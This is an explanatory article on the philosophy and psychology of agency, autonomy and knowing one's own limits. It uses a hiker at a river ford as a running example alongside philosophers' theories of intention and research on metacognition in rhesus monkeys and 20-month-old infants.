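# Knowing one's own limits, agency and autonomy

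## What do agency, autonomy and knowing one's limits mean?

Agency is the capacity to act for reasons or towards goals, as opposed to being moved. Autonomy is self-government, meaning that an agent directs its conduct by its own aims and judgements. Philosophers have long argued about both, and doctors and lawyers rely on the idea of autonomy whenever they let a person decide for herself. Self-assessment is an agent's estimate of whether it has the capacities a particular task requires, and it has mostly been a subject for psychologists.

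Agency, autonomy and knowing one's limits all matter when someone has to choose between doing a thing alone and getting help. A person who overrates herself may go ahead confidently and fail, while one who knows where her competence ends can stop there and ask. The second person is better informed, but whether she is also more of an agent, or more in charge of herself, depends a good deal on what these words mean, and people use nearly all of them in more than one sense.

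Suppose a hiker reaches a river late in the afternoon. The hut where she plans to sleep is on the other side. She can wade across alone now, or wait until morning, when a guide will come by.

### Agency

Most philosophers of action start from intentional action. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Agency* traces the standard view to Elizabeth Anscombe (1957) and Donald Davidson (1963). On this view, an agent is a being that can act intentionally, which at least typically means acting for a reason. Anscombe and Davidson took from Aristotle the idea that a reason has two parts, a goal and a belief about how to reach it. For example, a hiker wades across a stream because she wants to be at the hut by dark and thinks that crossing here will get her there. Many later philosophers hold that an intention is a distinct mental state rather than just a desire plus a belief, but they have mostly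 kept the link between intentions and reasons.

She need not intend everything she does by wading. If she frightens a heron off the bank, she has done that too, because the same event is intentional under another description, "crossing the river". Her intention also has to cause the movement in the right way. If deciding to step in unnerves her so much that her knees give way and she falls into the water, she has not acted, even though her intention put her in the river as she intended. In Davidson's original case, a climber means to let go of the man on his rope, but this unnerves him so much that he loses his grip before he can do it. Philosophers call this a deviant causal chain, and they have found it hard to say what distinguishes it from a normal one.

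Many creatures act purposefully without anything much like a goal and a plan in mind. To cover them, Barandiaran and colleagues (2009) proposed a notion of minimal agency, which the encyclopedia describes alongside the standard view. A minimal agent, such as a bacterium, is a unified thing, distinct from its surroundings, that does something by itself in line with a goal or norm. It does so by adjusting its exchanges with the environment and keeping its own metabolism going.

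Chai and Railton (2025), in *Agency in Humans and AI*, draw the boundary differently, treating agency as a profile of several capacities that each come in degrees. Their agents include a sponge larva that swims towards light and looks for a place to anchor on a reef, and a robot vacuum cleaner that learns the map of a room. Barandiaran and colleagues would have to exclude the vacuum cleaner because it has no metabolism. The minimum requirements for agency remain unsettled.

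A deer on the hiker's bank might step in, feel the current, back out and try again upstream. In *Taking Ourselves Seriously, Getting It Right*, the philosopher Harry Frankfurt (2005) describes a similar case, an insect that dodges his attempts to swat it. He says the insect behaves intelligently because it keeps adjusting its movements to what is happening, although it does not deliberate. It cannot step back from its impulses and judge them. Reflective agency is the agency of beings who can do this, as the hiker does when she notices an urge to get into the water and wonders whether to trust it.

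Frankfurt thinks that a creature without this ability could not make a decision or have a reason for doing anything, because a desire that one merely finds in oneself is not yet a reason to satisfy it. The standard view is less strict. On that view, the deer acts for reasons without any reflection if it has desires and beliefs that cause its movements in the right way. (Davidson himself would have denied that the deer acts for reasons, since he thought that only creatures with language have beliefs and desires of the relevant kind.) Another article in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy accommodates both views by ranking action in levels: involuntary behaviour, goal-directed activity such as a spider's, intentional action, and the autonomous acts of self-conscious human agents.

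The levels matter for self-assessment because it is hard to say what the deer is doing when it backs out. It may have at least a crude estimate of what its legs can manage in that current, or it may only be reacting to cold and pressure. The hiker can ask herself in words whether she can manage the current.

### Autonomy and independence

The Greeks first applied "autonomy" to self-governing city-states and rarely to individuals, according to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Autonomy*. The idea is harder to make sense of when applied to one person, because the governor and the governed are the same individual. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Personal Autonomy* (2002) frames the problem as how to distinguish between kinds of influence. Everything a person does has causes she did not choose. Some, such as brainwashing and addiction, take away her control over the decision,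 while others are just part of how she decides. A theory of autonomy has to explain the difference, and philosophers disagree about how to do so.

Independence means acting without help, permission or supervision from others. Many engineers call this autonomy. Chai and Railton define autonomy as the capacity to use one's other capacities "without external control or intervention", and people who grade AI agents by levels of autonomy use the word in broadly the same way. Chai and Railton list planning and self-monitoring together as a separate item, so a system could be highly independent but poor at monitoring itself.

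A person can have either autonomy or independence without the other. If the hiker looks at the water, decides that she would be foolish to try it and waits for the guide, she gives up some independence but still acts on her own judgement. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, an agent has to treat her own judgement about how to act as authoritative, even when she judges that she should follow someone else's advice. So deferral, which means handing a decision or task to someone else or pausing to ask, does not in itself reduce autonomy. If the hiker instead forded the river alone and without anyone's permission, driven by a compulsion to court danger that she hates in herself, she would be independent but have very little autonomy.

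Frankfurt gave the best-known explanation of why the compulsion is foreign to her even though it is her own desire, in an article published in 1971. People have first-order desires, which are desires to do things, and second-order desires, which are desires about their desires. When someone wants a particular first-order desire to be the one that moves her, she has what Frankfurt calls a second-order volition. On this hierarchical account, an agent governs herself when the desire that moves her is one she endorses in this way.

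Suppose two desires push the hiker to cross the river. She wants to reach the hut before dark, and she wants to show up the friends who doubted that she could do the trip. She is happy to act on the first desire and ashamed of the second. She governs herself if she crosses because she wants to reach the hut, but not if bravado makes her cross despite her shame. A teaching page at Pomona College describes two characters from the 1971 article who fall short in different ways. The unwilling addict takes the drug although he wants to act on a different desire. The wanton has no second-order volitions, so there is nothing for his will to match or conflict with. A wanton hiker might cleverly work out where the river is shallowest, but she would not care which of her desires led her to cross.

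Critics soon asked where the higher-order desire gets its authority, and whether it needs a still higher one to endorse it. Frankfurt revised the account several times in response. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Personal Autonomy* reports, he appealed first to an agent's decisive commitments and later to her satisfaction with her motives, meaning that she feels no restlessness or resistance when they move her. Gary Watson replaced the higher-order desire with the agent's judgements about which actions are worth performing, and Michael Bratman replaced it with her longer-term plans.

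All of these proposals compare one part of the agent's mind with another. A hiker who wants to cross, wants that desire to move her, and feels no inner resistance passes Frankfurt's test, even if she wrongly believes that she can keep her footing in fast water up to her thighs. Frankfurt calls the unity of will he has in mind "purely structural". It doesn't depend on what the desire is for or how much it matters, so someone who idly flicks away a crumb has it just as much. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that on accounts of this kind, the endorsing attitudes need not be especially rational or well-informed.

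Frankfurt's test therefore concerns whether crossing is worth doing, or at least whether she endorses her wish to cross, and not whether she can. This omission isn't a mistake, since he set out to explain how persons differ from wantons, not to predict who will make it across.

Some theories of autonomy come closer to covering the hiker's knowledge of their own strength. Christman, in *Autonomy, Self-Knowledge, and Liberal Legitimacy*, sets two conditions. The agent's values must be ones she would not repudiate if she reflected on how she came by them, and she must be competent to decide. Competence includes rationality, self-control, freedom from conditions such as psychosis, and "access to minimally accurate information". That information could include facts about one's own strength and balance, but the list has no separate entry for judging one's abilities. Anderson and Lux (2004), in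 *Knowing Your Own Strength*, argue that it should. Anyone who adds one must address a complaint that Christman takes seriously, that theories of autonomy already demand "herculean powers of self-knowledge" which few people have.

### Three kinds of limit

"Knowing one's limits" suggests a single boundary, and the hiker may be facing any of three.

She may be unable to ford the river at a spot where the guide could, because her balance is worse or she has never learned to read a current. This is a competence limit, a boundary set by what the agent can do. Competence limits shift with practice and equipment, and an agent can often get past them by relying on someone else's competence. *The Psychologist*, the magazine of the British Psychological Society, describes a barrister who needs to know where her knowledge of the relevant law ends so that she can start her research there.

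Or the river may be in full flood, so that nobody could cross on foot. This is a task limit, one set by the task itself, which nobody could complete with the means and information available. Missing information can also create a task limit. If the water is brown and nobody can see or probe the bottom, even an expert on the bank can't tell whether there is a hole in the middle. The guide's arrival would not help in either case, but a boat or a week without rain would.

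Or the park authority may have closed the ford to anyone without a guide. This is an authority limit, a boundary set by what the agent is permitted to do. It can apply even if the hiker is right that she could cross safely.

These limits are easy to confuse, and each confusion has different consequences. A hiker who mistakes a flood for a gap in her own skill will wait all night for a guide who can't get her across either. One who mistakes a closure for a judgment of her ability may feel insulted and wade in to prove herself. One who mistakes a gap in her own skill for a property of the river ("nobody could cross that") will go home without asking the one person who could have led her across. Strictly speaking, self-assessment deals only with competence limits, but an agent that has to decide whether to proceed, ask or give up also needs some understanding of the other two kinds.

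### Calibration and discrimination

People seldom know exactly where their competence ends. Usually the hiker has at best a degree of confidence that she will get across, and that confidence can be good or bad in two separate ways. Calibration is how closely her stated confidence matches her success rate. If she is well calibrated, she succeeds at about 80% of the tasks she gives an 80% chance. Discrimination is the ability to tell the tasks she will manage from those she will not.

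Suppose she comes to ten fords in a season and would get across eight of them on her own. Before each crossing, she writes down her chances. The table shows three ways she might fill in her notebook.

| Confidence at the eight fords she would manage | Confidence at the two she would not | Average confidence | Calibration | Discrimination |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 80% | 80% | perfect | none |
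| 95% | 75% | 91% | poor | perfect |
| 100% | 0% | 80% | perfect | perfect |

A hiker who puts her chance of crossing safely at 80% at every ford is right on average, but her estimate can't help her decide whether to cross a particular ford, because it is the same at the two that would sweep her away. A second hiker writes 95% at some fords and 75% at others, and fails at every ford she marked 75%. She is too confident overall, but her estimates separate the safe fords from the dangerous ones, so she would never go wrong if she waited for a guide whenever her estimate was below 90%. No cut-off could do this for the first hiker, whose estimates are all the same.

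There is a catch, which is that she has to know about the cut-off. If she takes her 75% at face value and thinks it good enough, she goes in and is swept off her feet. (With real people one would want far more than ten fords before judging either quality.)

*Flawed Self-Assessment*, a review of research in health, education and the workplace, reports that people overrate themselves and that, in many domains, their ratings of their own skill correlate only moderately or weakly with their performance. Overrating is a failure of calibration. A weak correlation is related to poor discrimination but not quite the same, because it usually compares different people rather than one person's different tasks. The review also found that other people sometimes predict a person's results better than she does. For example, a guide who has walked behind the hiker all day may well be a better judge of whether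 she can ford the river.

Even excellent self-assessment does not guarantee that she will use it. She may be sure that she cannot cross, and wade in anyway.

### Four readings of the question

The claim that knowing one's limits is agency has at least four possible meanings, and an argument for one may not support the others.

The claim may be that assessing oneself is an exercise of agency, something one does. To judge whether she can cross a river, the hiker throws in a stick to gauge the current, recalls the last river she crossed, prods the bottom with her pole and reaches a judgment. This looks like something she does. That would be less clear if the judgment simply came over her as a feeling of dread, so a defender of the claim has to explain which part of the process is her doing.

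A much stronger claim is that self-assessment is part of all agency, so that nothing could be an agent without some estimate of its own capacities. One clear case of an agent with no such estimate would refute this claim, so it has to hold for the hiker in her most thoughtless moments, for the deer, and, unless its defenders deny that minimal agency is agency, for the bacterium.

Another option is to make accurate self-assessment a requirement of autonomy but not of agency. The hiker who misjudges her strength is then still fully an agent, since she wades into the river intentionally and for a reason, but her misjudgement damages her autonomy. Anderson and Lux hold a view of this kind.

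Finally, self-assessment may be only an aid, like a map or a good pair of boots, and not part of any of these. It helps the hiker get to the hut alive. Without it she is more likely to drown, but she is no less an agent and no less autonomous. The barrister fits this view well, since she needs to know the gaps in her legal knowledge to win the case. So does a second example from The Psychologist, a teenage driver who ought to know how well he copes with bad roads before he takes his parents' car out in a winter storm.

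Some of these four readings are compatible, and one implies another. Tying a bootlace is an exercise of agency, but nobody thinks that all agency involves it. Similarly, one can accept that self-assessment is something we do and reject the bolder claim that every agent must have some estimate of its capacities. If that bolder claim is true, every autonomous agent needs such an estimate too, since it is an agent. Everyone agrees that self-assessment is useful, so the view that it is an aid is controversial only when its defenders add that it is nothing more.

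The readings also differ in how much knowledge they require. An estimate can be part of agency even if it is wildly wrong, since a hiker who carefully reaches the wrong verdict has still exercised her agency in reaching it. The kind of autonomy requirement that Anderson and Lux defend is met only if the estimate is reasonably accurate.

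## Does intending to act require a belief that one can succeed?

One argument for the strongest reading, that every agent must have some estimate of her own capacities, starts from intention. If the hiker intends to cross the river tonight, she presumably believes she will cross it. If she believes she will, she presumably thinks she can. So anyone who intends to do something has assessed her own capacities, at least implicitly. Philosophers have argued mostly about the first step, whether intending to do something involves believing one will do it. The second step is also weaker than it looks, because people sometimes expect to succeed by luck or with a friend's help.

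### Intention as a kind of belief

Paul Grice defended the first step in "Intention and Uncertainty" (1971). According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intention* (2009), he found it peculiar to say "I intend to do it, but I might not". If the hiker said this about the river, her friends would probably conclude that she hadn't made up her mind. The oddity is easy to explain if intending to cross involves believing that she will. Anscombe also noticed that people normally express an intention in the same words they would use to make a prediction, such as "I am going to cross".

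This evidence is only suggestive. People also say "I will probably go to the store", and *Uncertainty and Intention* uses such sentences against two popular theses, that intending to go implies believing that one will go and that intending to go commits one to going. The speaker seems to have an intention of some kind, but either she doesn't fully believe that she will go or her intention doesn't fully commit her to going, so at least one of the theses looks false.

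Grice also asked what would entitle the hiker to her belief. She hasn't reached the far bank yet, and if she could believe that she would get there merely because she had decided to, her decision would be "licensed wishful thinking". He answered that she infers that she will cross from her knowledge that her will is set on it and from premises about her own abilities. Of these theories, Grice's gives self-assessment the clearest role. But Sarah Paul, who holds a similar view, thinks that such inferential knowledge is desirable and important for agents but is not what makes an action intentional, and *What we know when we act* agrees.

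Anscombe thought that an agent's knowledge of her own action does not rest on inference or observation. In *Intention*, she identifies intentional actions as those to which a certain sense of the question "Why?" applies. The question does not apply if the agent answers "I did not know I was doing that". The hiker can truthfully give this answer if someone asks why she is frightening the heron, so she is not frightening it intentionally. She could not truthfully say the same about crossing the river. She doesn't have to watch her legs to know that she is crossing, although looking may help her do it.

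If a hiker means to step on a flat rock but steps on the mossy one beside it, on Anscombe's view the mistake is in her performance, not her judgement. This makes her knowledge of what she is doing seem unlike an ordinary belief, which would be false in this case. Campbell, in *An Epistemology for Practical Knowledge*, suggests that this knowledge involves intention in the way that ordinary knowledge involves belief. Either way, the knowledge is about what she is doing, and she could have it without any opinion about how good she is at it.

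J. David Velleman treats an intention as a kind of belief, an expectation that brings about its own truth. In his early version, the hiker expects to cross and has a general desire to know what she is doing, so she is motivated to do what she expects of herself. Michael Bratman objected that this desire would make too many beliefs motivating. If she expects to trip on the doorstep of the hut, she should be motivated to trip.

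Velleman denies that an agent needs sufficient evidence before she forms the belief that she will do what she intends. She may form it if she knows that, once she does, it will be true and she will have enough evidence for it. She meets this condition if she knows what she intends and that her intention will be effective, which comes close to knowing her own ability. Critics reply that the condition would also let someone believe that she can leap a great chasm, without any evidence that she can, as long as she knows that the belief will carry her over. Kieran Setiya proposes instead that knowing how to do something exempts an agent from needing the evidence in advance.

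### The carbon copier

Before photocopiers, people made duplicates by putting carbon paper between sheets of paper and pressing hard enough as they wrote to mark every sheet. Davidson imagined a writer trying to make ten legible copies this way. The writer neither knows nor confidently believes that he is succeeding. But Davidson thought that if all ten copies are legible, the writer is certainly making them intentionally.

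If Davidson is right, a person can intend to do something, or do it intentionally, without outright believing that they will succeed. But his case is compatible with weaker belief requirements, since the copier believes that he is writing and that pressing harder improves his chances, and he gives himself some chance of success. Davidson also held that one cannot intend what one believes to be impossible.

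The copier may be as unsure about the paper as about himself. Setiya's example, retold in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, concerns ability directly. A patient recovering from paralysis isn't sure that she can clench her fist yet. Her hand is behind her back and under anaesthetic, so she can't see or feel what it does. She tries, and the fist closes. She seems to have clenched it intentionally without believing that she was doing so. Bratman describes a man who intends to mail some bills on his way to work. Because he knows he is forgetful, he doesn't believe that he will mail them, though on Grice's view he must believe this in order to intend it.

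Some defenders of the belief requirement answer that the patient intends only to try to clench her fist, and that she believes she is trying. But then she would have done what she intended even if her hand had stayed open, which seems wrong. The answer also doesn't help with the forgetful man, who may not believe that he will even try.

Others say that the copier does know that he is making ten copies. "She is crossing the road" can be true even if a car hits her a moment later. Likewise, "he is making ten copies" may be true, and he may know it, even if the last copy doesn't come out. Kirley argues in *Intentional Action, Know-how, and Lucky Success* that this newer defence fails. Even if the defence succeeds, it gives little support to the argument from intention to self-assessment, because one can know that one has started a task without having a view about whether one can finish it.

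### Degrees of confidence

The belief requirement may go wrong by treating belief as all or nothing. Sinhababu (2013), in *The Desire-Belief Account of Intention Explains Everything*, quotes a weaker condition from Setiya. Someone who does a thing intentionally must believe that she is doing it, be more confident that she is doing it than she would otherwise be, or be doing it by doing other things that meet one of these conditions. The copier easily meets this condition, since he is surely more confident that he is making ten copies than he would be if he were barely touching the page.

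Such confidence has two components. The hiker can't cross without trying, so her confidence that she will cross should equal her confidence that she will try, multiplied by her confidence that she would succeed if she tried. Suppose that before deciding, she thinks there is a 50% chance that she will try and an 80% chance that she would succeed if she did. She is then 40% confident that she will cross. Deciding to go raises the first figure to nearly 100% and her overall confidence to nearly 80%, without changing her estimate of her own ability. The forgetful man doubts whether he will try, while the copier doubts whether trying will be enough.

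Setiya's condition therefore requires very little self-assessment. If the hiker gave herself no chance of succeeding, deciding to cross could not raise her confidence, because anything multiplied by zero is zero. But any chance above zero is enough, even 2%. The estimate can also be badly wrong, so a hiker who gives herself 99% can meet the condition at a ford where she will drown. The final clause weakens the condition further, since an agent with no confidence in the result may still be confident that she is taking the steps towards it.

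### Plans and consistency

Bratman requires less than Grice did. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he thinks of intentions as plans, which people tend to keep without reconsidering and use as starting points for working out what else to do. Planning lets people decide in advance for moments when they would have no time to think or would think badly. It also lets them coordinate with others and with their own later selves. Bratman argues that plans do this best when they are consistent with one another and with the planner's beliefs. So it is irrational for the hiker to intend to cross tonight while believing that she won't, but not while leaving open whether she will succeed.

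This requirement leaves her with fewer options to weigh. Suppose she has already arranged to meet a friend at the hut tonight. She could wade, walk to a bridge far downstream, or camp where she is and wait for the guide. Camping would mean missing her friend, and she believes she couldn't reach the hut by the bridge before morning, so she can drop both options without weighing them. Wading remains an option because she doesn't believe she would fail. If she could intend only what she was sure of managing, she would have to drop wading too, perhaps before she had looked properly at the water.

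The filter works on what she believes, true or false. A hiker who wrongly thinks that the ford is beyond her will drop it just as smoothly, and one who wrongly thinks herself a strong wader will keep it. Both have consistent plans. Bratman's original defence of consistency was pragmatic, that in the long run it helps people get what they rationally want. One could defend accurate beliefs about one's abilities in the same way, but that would make them useful in the way a good map is useful. Bratman has since argued that consistency also allows a form of self-governance that is valuable in itself, but this too is an argument for consistency and not for accuracy. (Ernest Sosa makes a stronger claim, that choosing well which shots to take is part of performing well.)

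Bratman's requirement is also a norm of rationality, which people can break. A hiker who intends to cross while convinced that she won't is irrational, but the norm does not imply that she has no intention.

Bratman thinks that one can do something intentionally without intending to do it. In his example, a player aims at two targets, one with each hand, which are wired so that she can hit either but not both. It may make sense for her to aim at both, and if she hits the left one, she does so intentionally. But she can't rationally intend to hit the left one and also intend to hit the right one, because she knows she can't do both. Bratman concludes that she intended only to try for each. Hugh McCann objects that this multiplies intention-like states. An alternative is that she did intend to hit each target, and that the demand for consistency can be outweighed. If Bratman is right, a feasibility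 condition on intending would not automatically apply to every intentional action.

### Control and knowledge of ability

Some philosophers deny that the copier makes the ten copies intentionally, because his success depends too much on luck. Michael Thompson compares the copier's writing to buying a lottery ticket. This suggests another way that intentional action could depend on self-knowledge, since succeeding intentionally may require control, and control may require knowledge.

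*Practical Knowledge First* (Pavese 2022) explains intentional action in terms of knowledge. A clown who tumbles for an audience does so intentionally, unlike a klutz who trips. Pavese thinks the difference is that the clown knows what he is doing, but this must be the right kind of knowledge, since the klutz may notice halfway down that he is tumbling. Knowledge that comes from knowing how to tumble isn't enough, because a trained clown who trips on the stairs may recognise his fall thanks to his training. Pavese therefore adds that the agent must know that she is doing one thing in order to do another. The copier seems to meet this last condition, since he knows that he is pressing hard in order to make ten copies.

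Much of this knowledge is about things other than the agent's powers. In an example from Pavese's *Knowledge, Action, and Defeasibility*, someone can intentionally sabotage a rival by putting sleeping drugs in his drink only if she knows a fact about the drugs, that they will harm his performance. Knowing how to tumble is closer to self-knowledge, but a clown who knows how to tumble can still be quite wrong about how well he does it.

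Pavese also describes a basketball player, Mary, whose fan has implanted a device in her head that will take over her movements if the fan predicts she will miss. Mary knows this, but she would not feel the difference if the device took over. She shoots, and the device stays off. Pavese argues that she shot intentionally, although for all she knew the device was controlling her movements.

Shepherd and Carter (2023), in *Knowledge, Practical Knowledge, and Intentional Action*, deny that an agent even has to know what she is doing to do it intentionally. Their example is the baseball player Albert Pujols, who batted .359 in 2003, meaning that he got a hit in a little over a third of his official attempts. The major-league average was .263. Shepherd and Carter find it hard to accept that luck rather than control explains all 212 of his hits that season. Yet even if he correctly believes during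 a swing that he is getting a hit, he doesn't know it, because he could easily have been wrong. Intentional action is compatible with more failure in similar circumstances than knowledge is.

John Schwenkler had already accepted that such cases exist but thought they were decidedly unusual. Shepherd and Carter think they are common, and mention a cook who intends to crack eggs without spilling any and often fails. Their companion paper, *Intentional action and knowledge-centred theories of control*, also rejects the proposal that control requires know-how.

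Shepherd and Carter's Pujols believes he will succeed, so his case counts against a knowledge requirement but not a belief requirement. Their golf figures, however, support an argument against the belief requirement. A professional sinks about 30% of 12-foot putts. If she is well calibrated, she gives herself about a 30% chance of sinking the next one and doesn't believe she will. If intending to sink it required that belief, she would have to overrate her chances to intend it, and people who judged their abilities accurately could not intend to do anything difficult.

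More plausibly, she intends to sink the putt and knows that she will probably miss. This breaks Bratman's rule only if thinking that she will probably miss counts as believing that she will miss. Philosophers such as Richard Holton avoid a sharp line by allowing partial intentions alongside partial beliefs. In *Autonomy as Practical Understanding*, Hadisi treats intentional action itself as a matter of degree that depends on how much practical knowledge the agent has.

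### How good the estimate has to be

Davidson's condition, that one can't intend what one believes to be impossible, handles these examples best. But an agent can meet this condition without having any estimate of her abilities. If the deer on the riverbank has no beliefs about what it can do, it doesn't believe that crossing is impossible. So the condition doesn't support the claim that all agents assess themselves. It is more plausible that someone who has asked herself whether she can do something, and still intends to do it, must think she has some chance of succeeding.

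None of these arguments shows that her estimate must be accurate. Pavese's view comes closest, because it requires knowledge, and nobody can know something false. But the agent has to know what she is doing, and she can know that while being badly wrong about her strength. A hiker who overestimates herself, wades into the river and loses her footing has not crossed it, but she did wade in intentionally and knew that she was wading.

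## Is judging one's own competence something an agent does?

A hiker who wades into a river on a bad estimate of her strength has still acted, but it doesn't follow that forming the estimate was also something she did. Testing the current looks like something she does, but a feeling that she would be fine may have come over her as hunger might.

The philosophers Joëlle Proust and Ernest Sosa have worked out in some detail how judging one's own competence could be part of what an agent does. Proust starts from small mental actions, such as trying to remember a word, and Sosa starts from a hunter deciding whether to shoot.

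### Trying to remember a name

Suppose the hiker wants to tell the guide which river she is stuck at but can't immediately recall its name. She could search her memory or check the map. To choose sensibly, she needs metacognition, the monitoring and control of one's own thinking. In an interview with Richard Marshall, Proust says metacognition involves predicting whether one can perform a mental action, deciding how to act and evaluating the outcome.

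The hiker starts searching her memory for the name. Before any name comes to mind, she feels that she knows it, so she keeps searching and leaves the map in her pack. When a name occurs to her, she accepts it if it feels right and keeps searching if it feels slightly off. If nothing comes and the search takes longer than usual, she may start to feel that it is hopeless and reach for the map.

Proust calls such feelings noetic, and other philosophers call them epistemic. The hiker can have them without thinking about her memory, or even having the concept of memory. Proust thinks an animal can feel uncertain without knowing that it has a mind, just as it can feel hungry without knowing anything else about hunger. People can also assess themselves with concepts, as the hiker does if she reflects that she has always been bad at river names. Proust calls this analytic metacognition, and the kind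 based on feelings procedural metacognition.

People can feel that they know a name they can't recall. In a blog post, *How does metacognition work?*, Proust thinks this feeling comes from the way the search is going. She argues that it does not come from a glimpse of the stored name, since people can have a strong feeling of knowing based on partial information that is wrong. Recordings from single cells in rats suggest that the relevant cues include how soon brain activity starts, how intense it is and whether it becomes coherent. The brain learns how closely these cues have correlated with success and adjusts its later predictions.

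If Proust is right, the hiker has to start trying to remember before she can get this sort of estimate of whether she will succeed. The estimate can also be wrong, because ease and difficulty have many causes. Proust mentions that people are more inclined to believe sentences in a larger font, apparently because they read them more easily.

Proust holds that self-evaluation is part of every mental action but not of basic bodily ones, as de Freitas (2019) reports in *Agência epistêmica, naturalismo e normatividade*. When the hiker wades, she can see and feel where her feet are and correct them, but she gets very little such feedback when she searches her memory, so she has to rely on how the search feels. The theory therefore covers her attempt to judge whether she can ford the river, since judging is a mental action, but it doesn't imply that wading itself includes a judgement of her ability.

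### Choosing the shot

Sosa (2008), in *Knowing full well*, distinguishes several ways in which a performance can be good. An archer's shot is accurate if it hits the target, adroit if it shows skill, and apt only if its success manifests the archer's competence. A shot can be accurate and adroit without being apt. If a gust blows a skilful shot off course and a second gust happens to blow it back, the arrow hits the target, but not because of the archer's skill.

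An archer in a competition has to shoot when her turn comes, but Sosa's hunter, Diana, has to choose her shots, so she can do well or badly at choosing as well as at shooting. Suppose a hunter has been drinking and the day is stormy. He shoots anyway, taking more risk than he should. He happens to be just sober enough, the wind drops at the right moment, and his skill carries the arrow to the target. The shot is apt, but he should not have taken it. A hunter can also choose a shot well and miss.

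In the best kind of shot, which Sosa calls fully apt, the hunter succeeds through skill, and does so partly because she judged the risk competently. She has to consider whether her skill is intact, whether the light and wind are suitable, and how likely she is to hit the target given both. If she judges these things correctly because she is good at judging them, and shoots accordingly, it is no accident that she shot when her skill was sufficient.

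Sosa also counts holding fire as a performance if the hunter does it deliberately. A sleeping hunter doesn't shoot either, but she isn't doing anything. A hunter who deliberately holds fire aims to avoid failure, and she can do so competently. Sosa accepts the awkward consequence that a hunter who passes up an easy shot out of timidity has, in a narrow sense, performed well, because she has also avoided failure. But he argues that she has still chosen badly, because she responded to the risk with cowardice. A hunter can therefore misjudge her limits by putting them too low as well as too high.

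This is a weaker argument for agency than it first seems, because Sosa uses "performance" very broadly. Bridges, thermostats and hearts can all perform well, and he says it would be a stretch to call even a puppet an agent. People differ from all of these in having reasons that motivate them. So even if Diana's risk assessment is a performance that one can grade for skill, it might be no more her doing than her heartbeat is. Sosa allows the assessment to be implicit, which makes this possibility harder to dismiss. Her holding fire is a much clearer case of agency, because she does it for a reason, which her assessment supplies.

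Sosa does not treat self-assessment as part of all action either. The drunken hunter in his example is an agent, since he shoots intentionally and even skilfully, although he would have been a better hunter that day if he had judged his own competence better.

### Monkeys that could decline a test

Diana could explain why she didn't shoot, but animals and infants can't explain such choices, so experimenters have let them opt out of a task and observed when they do.

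Hampton (2001), in *Rhesus monkeys know when they remember*, tested two male rhesus monkeys. A monkey saw a picture, waited, and then had to pick it out from a set. It could decline the test on two-thirds of the trials and had to take it on the rest. According to *Are there Metacognitivists in the Fox Hole?*, a study of an Arctic fox that also summarises Hampton's work, the monkeys got a less preferred food when they declined.

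The compulsory tests are there for comparison. Suppose that after a long wait a monkey remembers half the pictures and must guess among four options on the rest. If it has to take every test, it will get all of the first half right and a quarter of the second, or 62.5% overall. If it declines tests at random, it will do no better on the ones it takes. But if it declines only the tests where it would have to guess, it will get all the others right. A monkey that does better on the tests it chooses than on the compulsory ones must be using something correlated with remembering.

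Hampton's monkeys did worse after longer delays when they had to take the test, but remained accurate when they could decline it. They also declined more tests after long delays. A rule such as "decline after a long wait" would explain why they declined more often, but not why they were more accurate on the tests they chose to take. After a given delay, the rule would make them decline tests on pictures they remembered as well as on ones they had forgotten.

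Two monkeys are a small sample, and critics suggested that trained animals might just learn which trials to avoid. Templer and Hampton (2011), in *Rhesus monkeys (Macaca mulatta) show robust evidence for memory awareness*, responded with several tests of whether the behaviour carries over to new situations. Templer, Brown and Hampton (2018), in *Rhesus monkeys metacognitively monitor memories of the order of events*, showed monkeys five pictures one after another and asked which of two had come first. When the two had appeared close together in the sequence, the monkeys made more mistakes and were more likely to avoid the test. A recent review, *Metacognition in nonhuman primates*, concludes that rhesus monkeys can accurately monitor some of their memories.

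### Infants who could ask for help

Declining a test only lets the monkey avoid it. Goupil, Romand-Monnier and Kouider (2016), in *Infants ask for help when they know they don't know*, gave 20-month-olds a way to get the answer from someone else. An experimenter hid a toy under one of two boxes, and after 3, 6, 9 or 12 seconds the infant had to point to the right one. On some trials the experimenter hid the toy behind a curtain, so the infant could not know where it was.

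In training, half of the eighty infants learned that if they looked at their parent, the parent would push the correct box forward. The other half had no such option. When they pointed to a box, the infants who could ask for help chose correctly 66% of the time, compared with 56% for the others and 50% expected from guessing. Those who could ask for help did so more often after longer delays and when they hadn't seen where the toy went.

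The children made fewer errors than the other group but gave about the same proportion of correct answers, as one would expect if they asked for help when they were about to go wrong. If they had done better only because they enjoyed involving their parents and tried harder, they should have found the toy more often.

It is surprising that only errors fell when the infants had seen where the toy was hidden. An infant who has forgotten where the toy is will still guess right half the time, so asking instead of guessing should also reduce correct answers, as it did when the infants hadn't seen the hiding place. Those who had seen it may have asked mostly when they would otherwise have misremembered, or the drop in correct answers may have been too small to detect, since infants in the help group asked fewer than 1.5 times each on average.

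Goupil and colleagues also considered whether infants had simply learned to ask on difficult trials. The infants had little chance to learn this, with at most two trials at each level of difficulty, and they didn't ask more often as the session went on. Infants might also turn to a parent automatically whenever no answer comes to mind. Fifteen of the infants who had never learned to ask sometimes looked at their parents, but no more often on the harder trials.

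Of the 40 infants who could ask, 14 never did. They were right only 56% of the time, the same as the infants without the option, while those who asked were right 72% of the time. The infants sorted themselves into these two groups, so asking may not explain the whole difference. Those who asked also tended to have larger vocabularies, although this difference wasn't statistically significant. The ones who never asked may have felt sure of themselves, or they may have felt unsure without understanding that they could ask. (Outside the laboratory, according to *Growing Communicators*, toddlers seek information or help from their caregivers about five times an hour.)

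### Monitoring oneself or sizing up the options?

The philosopher Peter Carruthers doubts that such behaviour involves any self-monitoring. Langland-Hassan explains in *Unwitting Self-Awareness?* that, for Carruthers, metacognition requires a creature to apply concepts of mental states to its own mind. On this view, a monkey that has no concept of belief or memory can't metacognize. Carruthers thinks people form thoughts about their own minds with the same ability they use to interpret others. Proust reports that a 2012 article by Carruthers and Ritchie explains the animals' choices as the control of appetite.

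On this account, the monkey wants the better food but only weakly expects to get it by touching any of the pictures, while the lesser food is certain. It takes the lesser food because that is the more attractive option overall. This choice requires it to compare prospects in the world, but it need not notice anything about its own memory.

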